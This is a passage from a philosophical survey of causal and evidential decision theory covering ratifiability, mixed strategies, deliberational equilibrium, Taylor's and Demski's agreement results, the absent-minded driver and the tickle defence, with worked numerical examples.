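| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. With Harper's utilities, if the man decides to stay, staying has an expected utility of −99 and leaving has one of −1. If he decides to leave, the figures are reversed, so neither pure option is ratifiable.

An even mixture of staying and leaving can be ratifiable. Suppose the man tosses a fair coin, and Death can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land. Once the man has decided to toss, he thinks Death equally likely to be in either city. Staying, leaving and tossing are then all worth −50, so he has no reason to abandon the toss.

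If Death can also foresee how the coin lands, the toss is worth −99, because Death will almost always be where the coin sends the man. Staying is worth −50 to someone who has decided to toss, since he thinks it equally likely that Death foresaw heads or tails. He therefore has a reason to abandon the toss, so the mixture is unratifiable too.

Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) has the same instability with very unequal stakes. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Let pressing be worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let refraining be worth 0. If p is his probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth

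10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/11.

Suppose Paul would be 95% confident of being a psychopath if he decided to press, and 5% confident if he decided to refrain. Pressing is then worth −94.5 if he has decided to press and 4.5 if he has decided to refrain, so neither option is ratifiable. Before deciding, Paul probably thinks he is not a psychopath, and CDT applied to those beliefs favours pressing. Egan and many others find this verdict plainly wrong.

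The problem is awkward for a theorist who uses ratifiability as a scope condition, because most people who consider it think that Paul should refrain, not that decision theory should be silent. Lexical ratificationism does no better, since it falls back on CDT, which recommends pressing.

### When does a ratifiable mixture exist?

Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 1985 that a problem can have several ratifiable pure options, one, or none. Newcomb's problem has one, Death in Damascus has none, and Skyrms's Nice Demon has two. In Nice Demon, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and, if he is right, rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Each act is best once she has decided on it. If she starts out 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act, CDT values that act at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, so it recommends the act with the smaller reward.

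If mixed strategies count as options, there is always at least one ratifiable option under certain assumptions, as Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves for finitely many acts and states. He makes two assumptions about randomising:

- It costs nothing. An even mixture of A and B has exactly the average of their utilities in every state.
- It is not evidence in its own right. The agent's probabilities given an even mixture of A and B are the average of her probabilities given A and her probabilities given B.

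With two options the proof is short. Let D(x) be the amount by which A looks better than B once the agent has decided to do A with probability x. By Halpern's assumption about evidence,

D(x) = xD(1) + (1 − x)D(0).

If D(1) is zero or more, A is ratifiable. If D(0) is zero or less, B is ratifiable. Otherwise D(1) is negative and D(0) is positive, so D(x) equals zero for some x between 0 and 1. At that x, A, B and every mixture of them look equally good, because mixing carries no penalty, so the mixture with that x is ratifiable.

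For Paul's button, D(1) is −94.5 and D(0) is 4.5, so the ratifiable mixture presses with probability 4.5/99, or 1/22. Once he has decided on this mixture, he thinks his chance of being a psychopath is 1/11, and pressing and not pressing are both worth 0.

When there are more options, Halpern assigns to each mixture the set of mixtures that would look best once the agent had decided on the first. A mixture is ratifiable if it belongs to the set assigned to it. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one mixture is ratifiable, much as it guarantees a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone.

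This theorem implies that if the agent can always use an unpredictable random device without penalty, every finite problem has a ratifiable option and the scope condition excludes none of them. If only pure options count, the condition excludes both Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button. A theorist who proposes the condition therefore has to say whether the agent can randomise.

Harper thinks that relying on mixtures is no more objectionable here than in game theory. Mixtures are also sometimes clearly better than the pure options. In Reed Richter's example, two partners expect to choose alike. Each receives 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if their choices differ, and −1,000 if both choose the second. If both use the ratifiable mixture, with independent random devices, each chooses the first option with a probability of about 0.924 and has an expected utility of about 16.8,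 compared with 10 if both always choose the first option.

But Halpern's assumptions can easily fail. If tossing a coin lowers the utility of the man in Damascus by 1 unit, then after deciding to toss, he values tossing at −51 and choosing either option without tossing at −50, so the toss is no longer ratifiable. The same is true however small the reduction is. Halpern notes that randomising takes mental effort, and he does not accept Harper's description of such problems as pathological.

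Predictors can also respond to randomising. In Halpern's example, a very accurate predictor has put $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he thinks the agent will leave. If he responds to mixtures in the same way, tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable option. But if he puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees any randomising, anyone who has decided to randomise would prefer to take the red box. Anyone who has decided to take either box would prefer the other, so no pure or mixed option is ratifiable.

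Harper allows that the probabilities given a mixture may not be an average, but he does not always distinguish the two cases. He considers a version of Death in Damascus with an extra 5 units for staying, and again recommends an even mixture, because it guarantees an expected −47.5 wherever Death goes. That is the right strategy in a zero-sum game against Death. However, if the chance that Death goes to Damascus matches the man's own chance of staying, an even mixture is not ratifiable, since someone who had decided on it would expect −45 from staying for certain. The ratifiable mixture is then to stay with probability 0.525.

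In the Psychopath Button, it is unclear whether being a psychopath correlates with pressing, with the mixture Paul chooses, or with his willingness to use a lottery at all. If it correlates with pressing, so that anyone who presses is 95% likely to be a psychopath even if a lottery determined the choice, then the mixture is worth −94.5/22, or about −4.3, and Paul would be better off refraining. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that defences of CDT based on mixtures calculate expected utilities incorrectly in many of Egan's cases.

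### When the only ratifiable option is a bad one

Some problems have a ratifiable pure option that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has set the payoffs of three options as follows.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent who decides on A would rather have B, and vice versa. An agent who decides on C expects 1 from it and 0 from the others, so C is the only ratifiable pure option. Yet people who choose A or B nearly always receive 9, while those who choose C nearly always receive 1. CDT does not favour C either, unless the agent is already more than about 90% sure that the predictor foresaw C.

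Pruss (2025) discusses a similar case with three boxes. Box A pays $100 if the predictor foresaw A and $150 if he foresaw B. Box B pays $90 if he foresaw B and $140 if he foresaw A. Box C pays $1 if he foresaw C, and all other payoffs are zero. Only C is ratifiable. Pruss then lowers the prizes, so that box A pays $51 and box B $50 whenever the predictor foresaw either of them. Now A is ratifiable and obviously a better choice than C. Restoring the larger prizes raises every nonzero payoff of A and B and leaves C's payoffs unchanged, so it can hardly make C the right choice.

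This is a serious problem for the rule of choice. Skyrms proves that if the option an agent chooses remains ratifiable until the moment of choice, and her conditional probabilities change without sudden jumps, then it maximises causal expected utility at that moment. C meets these conditions, but it maximises causal expected utility only because deciding on C convinces her that A and B are worthless, and she need not have decided on C.

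Harper's answer is to randomise. An even mixture of A and B is ratifiable and worth 9.5, more than any pure option. He gives the same answer to an example of Skyrms's in which the only ratifiable pure option wins ten cents, while a mixture of the other two options has an expected value of about $73. Randomising works as long as the predictor treats someone who mixes A and B as equally likely to choose either. If the predictor instead treats everyone who randomises as a C-chooser, any mixture of A and B is worth nothing, and C is again the only ratifiable option.

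Using ratifiability only as a scope condition avoids the bad advice, but the case remains within the theory's scope because C is ratifiable. Ordinary CDT will usually recommend A or B, and the agent will then wish she had chosen the other. To exclude the case, a theorist would need a stronger condition, such as requiring the option the theory recommends to be ratifiable, but that condition would exclude other problems too.

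Rabinowicz came to reject both the rule and weaker versions of it. In 1985 he thought that stability should count for something, even if other considerations could outweigh it. He withdrew this view in *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), arguing that stability gives the agent no reason for or against any option.

### Equilibrium of belief

Some causal decision theorists think that unstable problems require neither a random device nor a restriction on scope. They start from Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent keeps updating her beliefs about what she will do. If the man in Damascus gives staying a probability of 0.6, he thinks Death is more likely to be in Damascus. Aleppo then looks better, so he starts to lean towards going there. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that, under plausible assumptions, the man's beliefs eventually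 settle at 0.5 for each city. He is then in a deliberational equilibrium, where neither city looks better to him and he has no reason to change his beliefs again.

Paul is in equilibrium when he gives a probability of 1/22 to pressing and 1/11 to being a psychopath. His ratifiable mixture has the same probabilities, but here he does not need a lottery. He believes he might press, sees pressing and refraining as equally good, and can pick either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz therefore denies that CDT tells a rational agent to press. He thinks such an agent should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

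Three versions of this view differ over whether the agent has to reach equilibrium. Frank Arntzenius (2008) holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium and should carry out the corresponding mixture. James Joyce (2012) holds that before she acts, an agent must use all the free evidence she can get. Deliberation keeps providing such evidence until she reaches equilibrium, and then she may pick any of the tied options. Armendt imposes neither requirement. In his view, CDT evaluates the options correctly at every moment by the agent's current beliefs, and an agent who runs out of time should act on the beliefs she has then.

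Armendt uses this to answer another of Egan's examples, in which a brain lesion both makes people attempt murder and spoils their aim. Mary wants to shoot a rival and at first thinks she would hit him, so CDT endorses shooting. When she notices that she is about to shoot, she concludes that she probably has the lesion and would miss, so CDT now endorses refraining. Armendt thinks Egan's mistake is to judge CDT by its earlier recommendation after Mary's beliefs have changed. He adds that the intuition in favour of refraining depends on stopping the deliberation at an arbitrary point, because if Mary came to see herself as someone who refrains, she would be confident of her aim again.

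On all three views, the agent may end up with an option that is not ratifiable. If the man picks Damascus, he will expect to meet Death there and will wish he had left. Joyce and Armendt accept this. Halpern agrees with Joyce that the agent should do what CDT recommends, and that later regret does not make the choice wrong. So these writers do not need to exclude unstable problems. But an agent with several ratifiable options may have several equilibria. Schwarz thinks that only the best of these are acceptable, and this requires a way to rank them.

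The equilibrium view is convincing for Death in Damascus, where the two cities are on a par, but less so for the Psychopath Button. If Paul picks pressing and this is still a sign of psychopathy, he should expect a disaster, whereas refraining would only lose him a small gain. A defender could say that pressing only to break a tie is no sign of psychopathy, since psychopaths press because they want to. That may be right, but it changes the evidence stipulated in the example.

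### Degrees of ratifiability

In *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), David James Barnett proposes treating ratifiability as a matter of degree, so that one unratifiable option can be better than another. The simplest measure is how far an option falls short of the best alternative once the agent has decided on that option. In Paul's case, pressing falls short by 94.5 and refraining by 4.5, so he should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box falls short by $1,000 and taking both boxes does not fall short. In the symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, both cities fall short by the same amount.

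Many people want these verdicts, which include one for a problem that Harper would exclude. But the simple measure does not help with the three-option case, where A and B each fall short by about 1 and C does not fall short at all, so the measure still ranks C first. A graded theory would need a subtler measure, or would need to weigh ratifiability against how well the agent can expect to do.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option she knows to be her best. Suppose Paul, in the button case, knows that he is not a psychopath and therefore that pressing would be best. Deciding to press would make him doubt that it is best, and on the graded theory this counts heavily against pressing. A defender might reply that by the time Paul pressed the button, he would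 no longer know that pressing was best. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether an agent can still know that an option is best when choosing it gives her evidence that it is not.

A theorist who tries to avoid instability by changing the decision rule, instead of restricting its scope, may also have to give up a principle that looks obvious. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* derives instability from this principle, which orthodox CDT satisfies, together with some minimal assumptions. Suppose two routes to work are equally good if the bridge is open, and the choice of route has no effect on the bridge. According to the principle, one route is at least as rational as the other overall exactly when it is at least as rational on the supposition that the bridge is closed. Most people would readily accept this.

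## What can be proved once the restrictions are in place?

Under act-state independence, EDT and CDT give the same advice. If the states are CDT's hypotheses K, then P(K|A) = P(K) for every act A, so

V(A) = Σ_K P(K|A) u(A,K) = Σ_K P(K) u(A,K) = U(A).

Dominance reasoning is also safe. If A is better than B in every state, then

V(A) − V(B) = Σ_K P(K) [u(A,K) − u(B,K)] > 0,

because each state has the same weight for both acts. The student with an exam could not subtract in this way, because her chance of passing depended on whether she studied.

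This proof needs only act-state independence, one of the four versions of the Cartesian condition. It never uses the probability of an act, so it works whether or not the agent predicts her own choices. The *acts only* version would not be enough. Suppose the two robots of the same design play Jeffrey's prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the other will choose as it does. EDT values confessing at 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 0 = −3.2 and silence at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.8. EDT therefore recommends silence and CDT recommends confessing, even though each robot's environment responds only to its acts.

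The result also holds under small departures from independence, but how small they must be depends on the stakes. If supposing an act shifts at most δ of probability between states, and the utilities of that act's outcomes span a range R, then V and U differ by at most δR for that act. They can therefore rank two acts differently only if CDT's values for the acts differ by no more than 2δR. In Newcomb's problem, R is $1,000,000 and CDT's values differ by $1,000, so agreement is guaranteed only while δ is below 0.0005. For a player who starts out thinking the box equally likely to be full or empty, this limit corresponds to the same 50.05% accuracy threshold as before.

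### When the agent knows her own strategy

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has an argument for agreement that does not start by assuming act-state independence. It uses a causal network with the arrows C → D → A and C → S, and arrows from A and S to the outcome. C stands for unobserved facts about the agent, such as the way of thinking a predictor has studied. D is the mixed strategy she settles on, A is her act, and S is the state, such as the contents of the opaque box.

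CDT and EDT treat this network differently. To evaluate an act, CDT deletes the arrows leading into A and then sets A to that act. EDT leaves the arrows in place, so that the act can be evidence about C and therefore about S. If the agent already knew all the direct causes of her act, the act could tell her nothing more about them and the two theories would agree. Demski's argument applies this idea to D, under four assumptions:

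- The agent evaluates acts, not strategies, and gives an act more than a minimal probability ε only if its expected utility is highest by her theory.
- Every act has a probability of at least ε, so that EDT can condition on it.
- When she evaluates her acts, she knows which mixed strategy she will settle on. This is his version of ratifiability.
- Her act has no direct cause except D. Demski calls this implementability.

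Write do(a) for setting the act to a from outside, as CDT does. For a strategy d,

P(S | A = a, D = d) = P(S | D = d) = P(S | do(a), D = d).

The first equality follows from implementability. Once the strategy is fixed, the act depends only on chance, so it gives no further evidence about the box. D therefore screens off A from S. The second equality holds because A does not cause S. Since the agent knows that D = d, both theories use these probabilities, so each act has the same expected utility under both theories and the same mixed strategies are acceptable.

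In Newcomb's problem, let m be the probability that the box is full, given the strategy the player knows she will adopt. Under both CDT and EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000m to her and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the only acceptable strategy is to take both boxes as often as the minimum probability ε allows. The two theories agree because EDT no longer recommends taking one box.

A one-boxer will object to the first assumption. If the predictor responds to strategies with 90% accuracy, a strategy of nearly always taking one box is better news than a strategy of nearly always taking both, so an evidential theorist could rank the strategies by this news and choose the first. Demski replies that an agent who knows her strategy gives every other strategy a probability of zero, so she cannot condition on adopting one. That is correct, but it shows how much the proof depends on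 the ratifiability assumption. Someone who thinks EDT should compare strategies before the agent knows which she will adopt has no reason to grant that assumption.

The agent's self-knowledge need not be perfect. Suppose she thinks several strategies are possible, but each gives every act a probability within about 1% of its true probability. Learning her act can then change the odds between any two of these strategies by at most a factor of about 1.02. As this margin of error shrinks, the evidential and causal values of each act converge, provided that her responses to her beliefs have no sharp jumps.

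Implementability is harder to accept. It fails in van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where something other than the decision can determine what both prisoners do. It fails in Sobel's Popcorn Problem, where a subliminal signal can send the cinema-goer to the lobby whatever she has decided. It also fails if Death can foresee how the traveller's coin will land, because his forecast and the toss must then have a common cause.

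Demski's defence is that an agent learns about causes by experimenting. If something else secretly influenced her supposedly random choices, her experiments would mislead her, and she would mistake hidden causes of her acts for their effects. So if implementability failed in a problem, she could never have learned that problem's causal structure from experience. He does not think this reply is very strong. Many agents never choose a mixed strategy, and those who do would need what he calls an absurd degree of trust in their randomising. He also offers a version in which D is the agent's beliefs about what she will do. This version needs no random device, but it still requires those beliefs to depend smoothly on their causes.

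A further example, XOR blackmail, made Demski much less optimistic. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a demand for money if either her house has termites or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. EDT recommends paying, since someone who gets the letter and pays has no termites. CDT recommends refusing, since paying does not remove termites. Demski's network treats an observation as a cause of the decision, so it cannot represent a letter whose arrival depends on how the agent would answer it. He had expected to dismiss such cases by arguing that an agent could never learn the supposed causal facts by experiment. But it seems clear that paying has no effect on the termites, and he admits that he does not know where this knowledge comes from.

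### When CDT accepts the best policy

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) uses a different restriction to prove the result in its title, which connects CDT with the choice of a whole policy. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before she observes anything. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), as it applies here, an agent who is unsure which of several situations she is in should weight each by how often she expects to be in it.

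A memoryless Cartesian environment starts in some state and moves from state to state until the problem ends. In each state the agent receives an observation, and the next state depends only on the current state and her act. She remembers nothing, so her policy can depend only on the current observation. The environment meets the *acts only* condition, but it can still represent a predictor who runs a copy of the agent, because Taylor treats the copy's choice as another occasion on which the agent acts.

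For a policy π, let F(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to be in state s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected utility of doing a in s and following π on every other occasion. CDT accepts π if every act that π may select after an observation maximises

Σ_s F(s) Q(s,a),

where the sum covers the states that produce the observation. This is a form of ratifiability, because it evaluates each act on the assumption that the agent otherwise keeps to π.

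Suppose a policy sometimes selects b after some observation, although a has a higher sum. Move a small amount of probability, h, from b to a. The expected utility of the policy changes by about

h Σ_s F(s) [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)],

which is positive, so the policy was not the best one. The approximation leaves out only the effects of departing from π on two or more occasions. These are proportional to h² or smaller, so they do not matter when h is small enough. Hence CDT accepts every optimal policy.

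Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who had published a similar result in 1997, introduced the problem that best illustrates it. An absent-minded driver has to pass two exits on his way home. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

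0 × (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

To apply CDT at an exit, the driver needs self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about where he is in the problem. He reaches the first exit once and the second with probability p, so he weights them 1 and p. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for a weighted total of 4p. Continuing is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p at the first exit, since he will face the same choice again, and 1 at the second, for a weighted total of 4 − 2p. The totals are equal when 4 − 2p = 4p, which gives p = 2/3. A driver who follows the best policy therefore has no reason to depart from it.

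The frequency weights are essential here. Another theory of self-locating belief gives each possible journey its ordinary probability and divides this equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. With these beliefs, the only policy CDT accepts is to continue with a probability of about 0.743, which has an expected utility of 1.316 instead of the optimal 1.333. EDT does recommend 2/3 with these beliefs, because adding up the value of being at each exit recombines each journey's divided probability and gives 4p − 3p² again. In a reply to Taylor, a reader proves that this also works in other memoryless environments. So CDT and EDT can both endorse the best policy in these problems, but they require different beliefs about where the agent is.

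The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because CDT also permits policies that are not optimal. Suppose the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for missing both. His expected utility is then 1 − p + 2p², and he should always continue, for a payoff of 2. But if he expects always to leave, he is sure that he is at the first exit and that he would leave at the second if he reached it. Continuing now would get him 0, so under CDT he should leave and get 1. CDT also permits continuing with probability 1/4, which has the lowest expected utility of any policy, 0.875. The driver at the two exits is like two people with the same goal, who can be stuck in a bad arrangement that neither can improve alone. Selecting the best of the permitted policies requires something besides CDT.

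### From copies to predictors

Taylor's framework makes CDT recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the player, and the player cannot tell whether she is the copy. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, she gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation by taking one box, because if she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. In Demski's argument, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Demski counts only the person in front of the boxes as the player, while Taylor also counts the copy. Demski later came to think that Taylor's framework represents decision problems better than his own network, partly because it lets a player who sees a full box doubt whether she is outside the simulation.

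Few stories about predictors mention a copy of the player, so in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask whether the result extends to other kinds of dependence. In an easy case, the predictor is 75% accurate, and the player can imagine that he tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads and consults a copy of her on tails. She might then be the real player after heads, the real player after tails, or the copy. Frequency weighting gives each a probability of 1/3, so taking one box is better by about $332,667.

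Their main example is more complicated. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose on two separate awakenings with no memory of the first, and who counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, and Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

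F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one. With these beliefs, CDT accepts cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and has an expected utility of about 2.19. It also accepts never cooperating, which has an expected utility of about 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and has an expected utility of about 1.68.

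A finite number of simulations can reproduce F only if F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, which rules out a square root, for example. But CDT considers only one departure from the policy at a time, so the simulations have to match only the effect of small changes in p. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a local match exists exactly when F is differentiable (roughly, when it has no jumps or corners). They also give a method without simulations, Generalised Generalised Thirding, which weights each place where the agent might be by how strongly events there respond to her policy. With either method, CDT accepts a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the expected utility as judged from the start, and the best policy always meets this condition.

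Differentiability excludes some simple predictors, such as one who fills the box if and only if the player's chance of taking one box is at least 1/2, because the probability that the box is full jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT accept the best policy. The results also require that, given the agent's policy, what one part of the environment does on one occasion is independent of what happens on other occasions.

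A causal decision theorist may also ask why the player should have these beliefs. Some people defend weighting by frequency for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, and it is natural when the predictor runs a copy of the player, but less so when he has only read her diary. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything certain to act exactly as the player does should perhaps count as a copy of her, however it works. This is reasonable for an infallible predictor, but it gives little support to treating Theodora as three simulations, since Theodora only tends to act like her twin.

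### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey tried to reconcile EDT with CDT around 1981 without copies or random devices. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. One person in five has the gene. The desire occurs in 90% of people with the gene and 10% of those without it, and people smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the desire and 0.1 if they do not. About 52% of smokers have the gene, compared with about 8% of non-smokers, so smoking looks like evidence of a higher cancer risk. But among people with the desire, 69% have the gene whether they smoke or not. If a woman knows she has the desire, she learns nothing more about whether she has the gene by smoking, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to abstain.

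The defence gets its name because the desire is like a telltale tickle. Few problems mention such a sign, so Eells argued that a rational agent always has a "metatickle", a proposition T that describes her beliefs and desires. In his view, a common cause C of act and state can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If so, P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C). Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the remaining steps. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the act is no evidence about C once the agent knows T. If the act was evidence about the state only through C, then P(S | A, T) = P(S | T), and EDT agrees with CDT. Demski regards his own theorem as a version of this defence, and Eells's claim about common causes plays the same role in the argument as implementability.

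In Jeffrey's version, which does not involve common causes, an agent chooses based on her beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation, and once she knows these, her act adds no information. Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get her to that point.

In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Let x be her probability of taking both boxes, and let g be how much more probable she thinks the million is if she takes one box than if she takes both. Then

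V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000g − 1,000,

so one box looks better whenever g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act, because by then she knows her own mind. Suppose, for example, that g = 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when she is undecided. One box looks much better at first, so x falls. It stops falling at about 0.0003, where g = 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If x fell any further, both boxes would look better and push it up again. She ends up almost sure to take one box, with what Skyrms called "those nagging Eellsian doubts". She reaches the causal theorist's answer only if she starts out more than 99.9% sure of taking both.

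Eells replied that an agent in a hurry to decide will avoid such states of indecision. Huttegger (2023) argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this amounts to a new theory, because EDT can account for an agent's hurry only through her preferences. He also doubts that hurry alone would lead her to take both boxes.

Huttegger's own model keeps Skyrms's rule for x but lets g shrink as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is inclined to do. If g starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, it falls below 0.001 in the tenth round. From then on, taking both boxes looks better, and x rises towards 1 even if it had been falling until then. Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too early, because she treats the equality of the two values as a sign that she has nothing left to learn, although her acts are still correlated with the contents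 of the box. This is a good reply to Skyrms, but it depends largely on the assumption that g eventually falls below 0.001.

Khan tests the model on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1.

| | Traveller stays | Traveller flees |
|---|---|---|
| Death goes to Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Death goes to Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

Let a be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and f her probability that he is there if she flees. By EDT, staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f, so staying is better whenever a + f is above 0.9. The comparison depends on the sum of a and f, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on the difference between two probabilities, which goes to zero in Huttegger's model. If a and f approach each other at the same rate, which Khan finds the most plausible assumption, their sum never changes.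 A traveller who starts with a = 0.01 and f = 0.99 will therefore become certain of staying, while one who starts with the same a and f = 0.85 will become certain of fleeing.

A causal decision theorist who deliberates to equilibrium ends in between. Khan puts the theorist's probability of fleeing at 0.474, although these payoffs and a Death who is right 99% of the time give about 0.449. An evidential deliberator who doesn't start at the same point can end there only if a and f approach each other at different rates, and at exactly the right speed relative to how fast the traveller changes her mind. Khan reasonably thinks this reconciliation looks forced.

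In the first case, the traveller ends up certain that she will stay but thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, although she began by believing that he almost always predicts correctly. Her deliberation seems to have removed the correlation between her act and Death's location without leading her to conclude, from her certainty that she will stay, that he is probably in the same city. A similar mistake does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque one contains. Demski's assumptions avoid the mistake because his agent bases her beliefs about the state on the strategy she knows she will adopt. If Death responds to that strategy and not to the result of her randomising, CDT and EDT both accept fleeing with probability 0.449.

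Huttegger concedes that reflection will not always remove the correlation. A player may believe that the predictor knows things about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by thinking. He says such a player does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts influences her choice. He regards agents with integrity as the most natural subject for decision theory, and claims agreement between EDT and CDT only for them.

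David Lewis had already objected to this kind of limit. He granted that a fully rational agent who knows herself cannot face a Newcomb problem, but thought that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". Someone who is unsure exactly how strong her desires are can still ask what it would be rational to do. Huttegger answers that real people may also fail to meet CDT's requirements, such as having probabilities for every relevant causal hypothesis, and that theories should be compared in their best versions. That is a fair way to compare them as ideals, but EDT and CDT can still disagree when a player's self-knowledge is only slightly incomplete. If taking one box would still raise her probability for the million by 0.002, EDT favours one box by $1,000, and CDT favours both boxes by the same amount.

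## Are the excluded cases real decisions?

A person who has just slipped off a ladder may care a lot where she lands, but she has nothing to decide, and nobody criticises decision theory for not covering her case. If Newcomb's problem were like this, a theorist could exclude it without losing any generality, since a theory of decision only has to cover decisions.

Richard Jeffrey eventually defended EDT in this way. He had earlier accepted Newcomb problems as decisions and thought that taking both boxes was correct. Ratifiability did not give that answer in every case, so he tried to repair it, which led to the proposal in *Probability Kinematics and Causality* (1993). In a later chapter, *Decision*, he stopped trying to solve Newcomb problems and argued that they are not decision problems.

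### What moves during a decision

As someone deliberates about an act A, her probability P(A) changes, and by the end it is close to 1 or 0. Jeffrey thought that in a genuine decision, her probability for any state S changes only because P(A) does, while P(S|A) and P(S|not A) stay constant. He called this constancy "rigidity". For example, a student might be 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. As she goes from 50% confident to certain that she will study, her probability of passing rises from 55% to 90%, but the two conditional probabilities do not change.

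Jeffrey's complaint about Newcomb problems is that they contain too much information. Let A be taking both boxes and let B be the predictor's having foreseen this. The story says that acts are good evidence about predictions and that predictions are good evidence about acts, which gives the player four probabilities:

p = P(B|A), p′ = P(B|not A), q = P(A|B), q′ = P(A|not B).

The probability of A and B together equals both pP(A) and qP(B). The probability of B without A equals both p′P(not A) and (1 − q)P(B). Dividing one equation by the other gives

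P(A)/P(not A) = qp′/((1 − q)p).

So the story already determines how likely the player is to take both boxes. If p and q are 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the odds are (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1, and she must consider herself equally likely to take one box or both. She cannot think either choice more likely without changing one of the figures. Jeffrey says that in ordinary problems we learn only p and p′, and q and q′ can vary with P(A).

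On its own this excludes very little, because EDT needs only p and p′, and a storyteller can leave out the other two. Levi warned that "right 90% of the time" can describe either pair. If p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, and the player becomes 99% sure that she will take both boxes, q rises to about 0.999, and nothing in the predictor's record rules that out. Jeffrey therefore needs a reason to think that p and p′ cannot stay fixed, and he finds one in whatever connects the act with the prediction.

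### The smoker and the gene

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously the idea of a smoking gene like the one in the tickle defence. The idea was wrong, but Jeffrey liked it because it was a Newcomb problem that a sensible person had once believed was real. In Jeffrey's version, the gene has a bad form and a good one.

| | Bad form | Good form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the smoker has it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
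| Probability of continuing to smoke, given this form | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of cancer, given this form | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Given the form of the gene, smoking and cancer are independent. If the smoker continues, her probability of cancer is

(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.0575/0.62 ≈ 0.093,

and if she quits it is

(0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.0095/0.38 = 0.025.

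Let continuing be worth 100 without cancer and 1 with it, and let quitting be worth 95 without cancer and 0 with it. These utilities match the differences in value that Jeffrey reports.

| What she knows about her gene | Value of continuing | Value of quitting | Probability that she continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.82 | 92.63 | 0.62 |
| She has the bad form | 80.20 | 76.00 | 0.9 |
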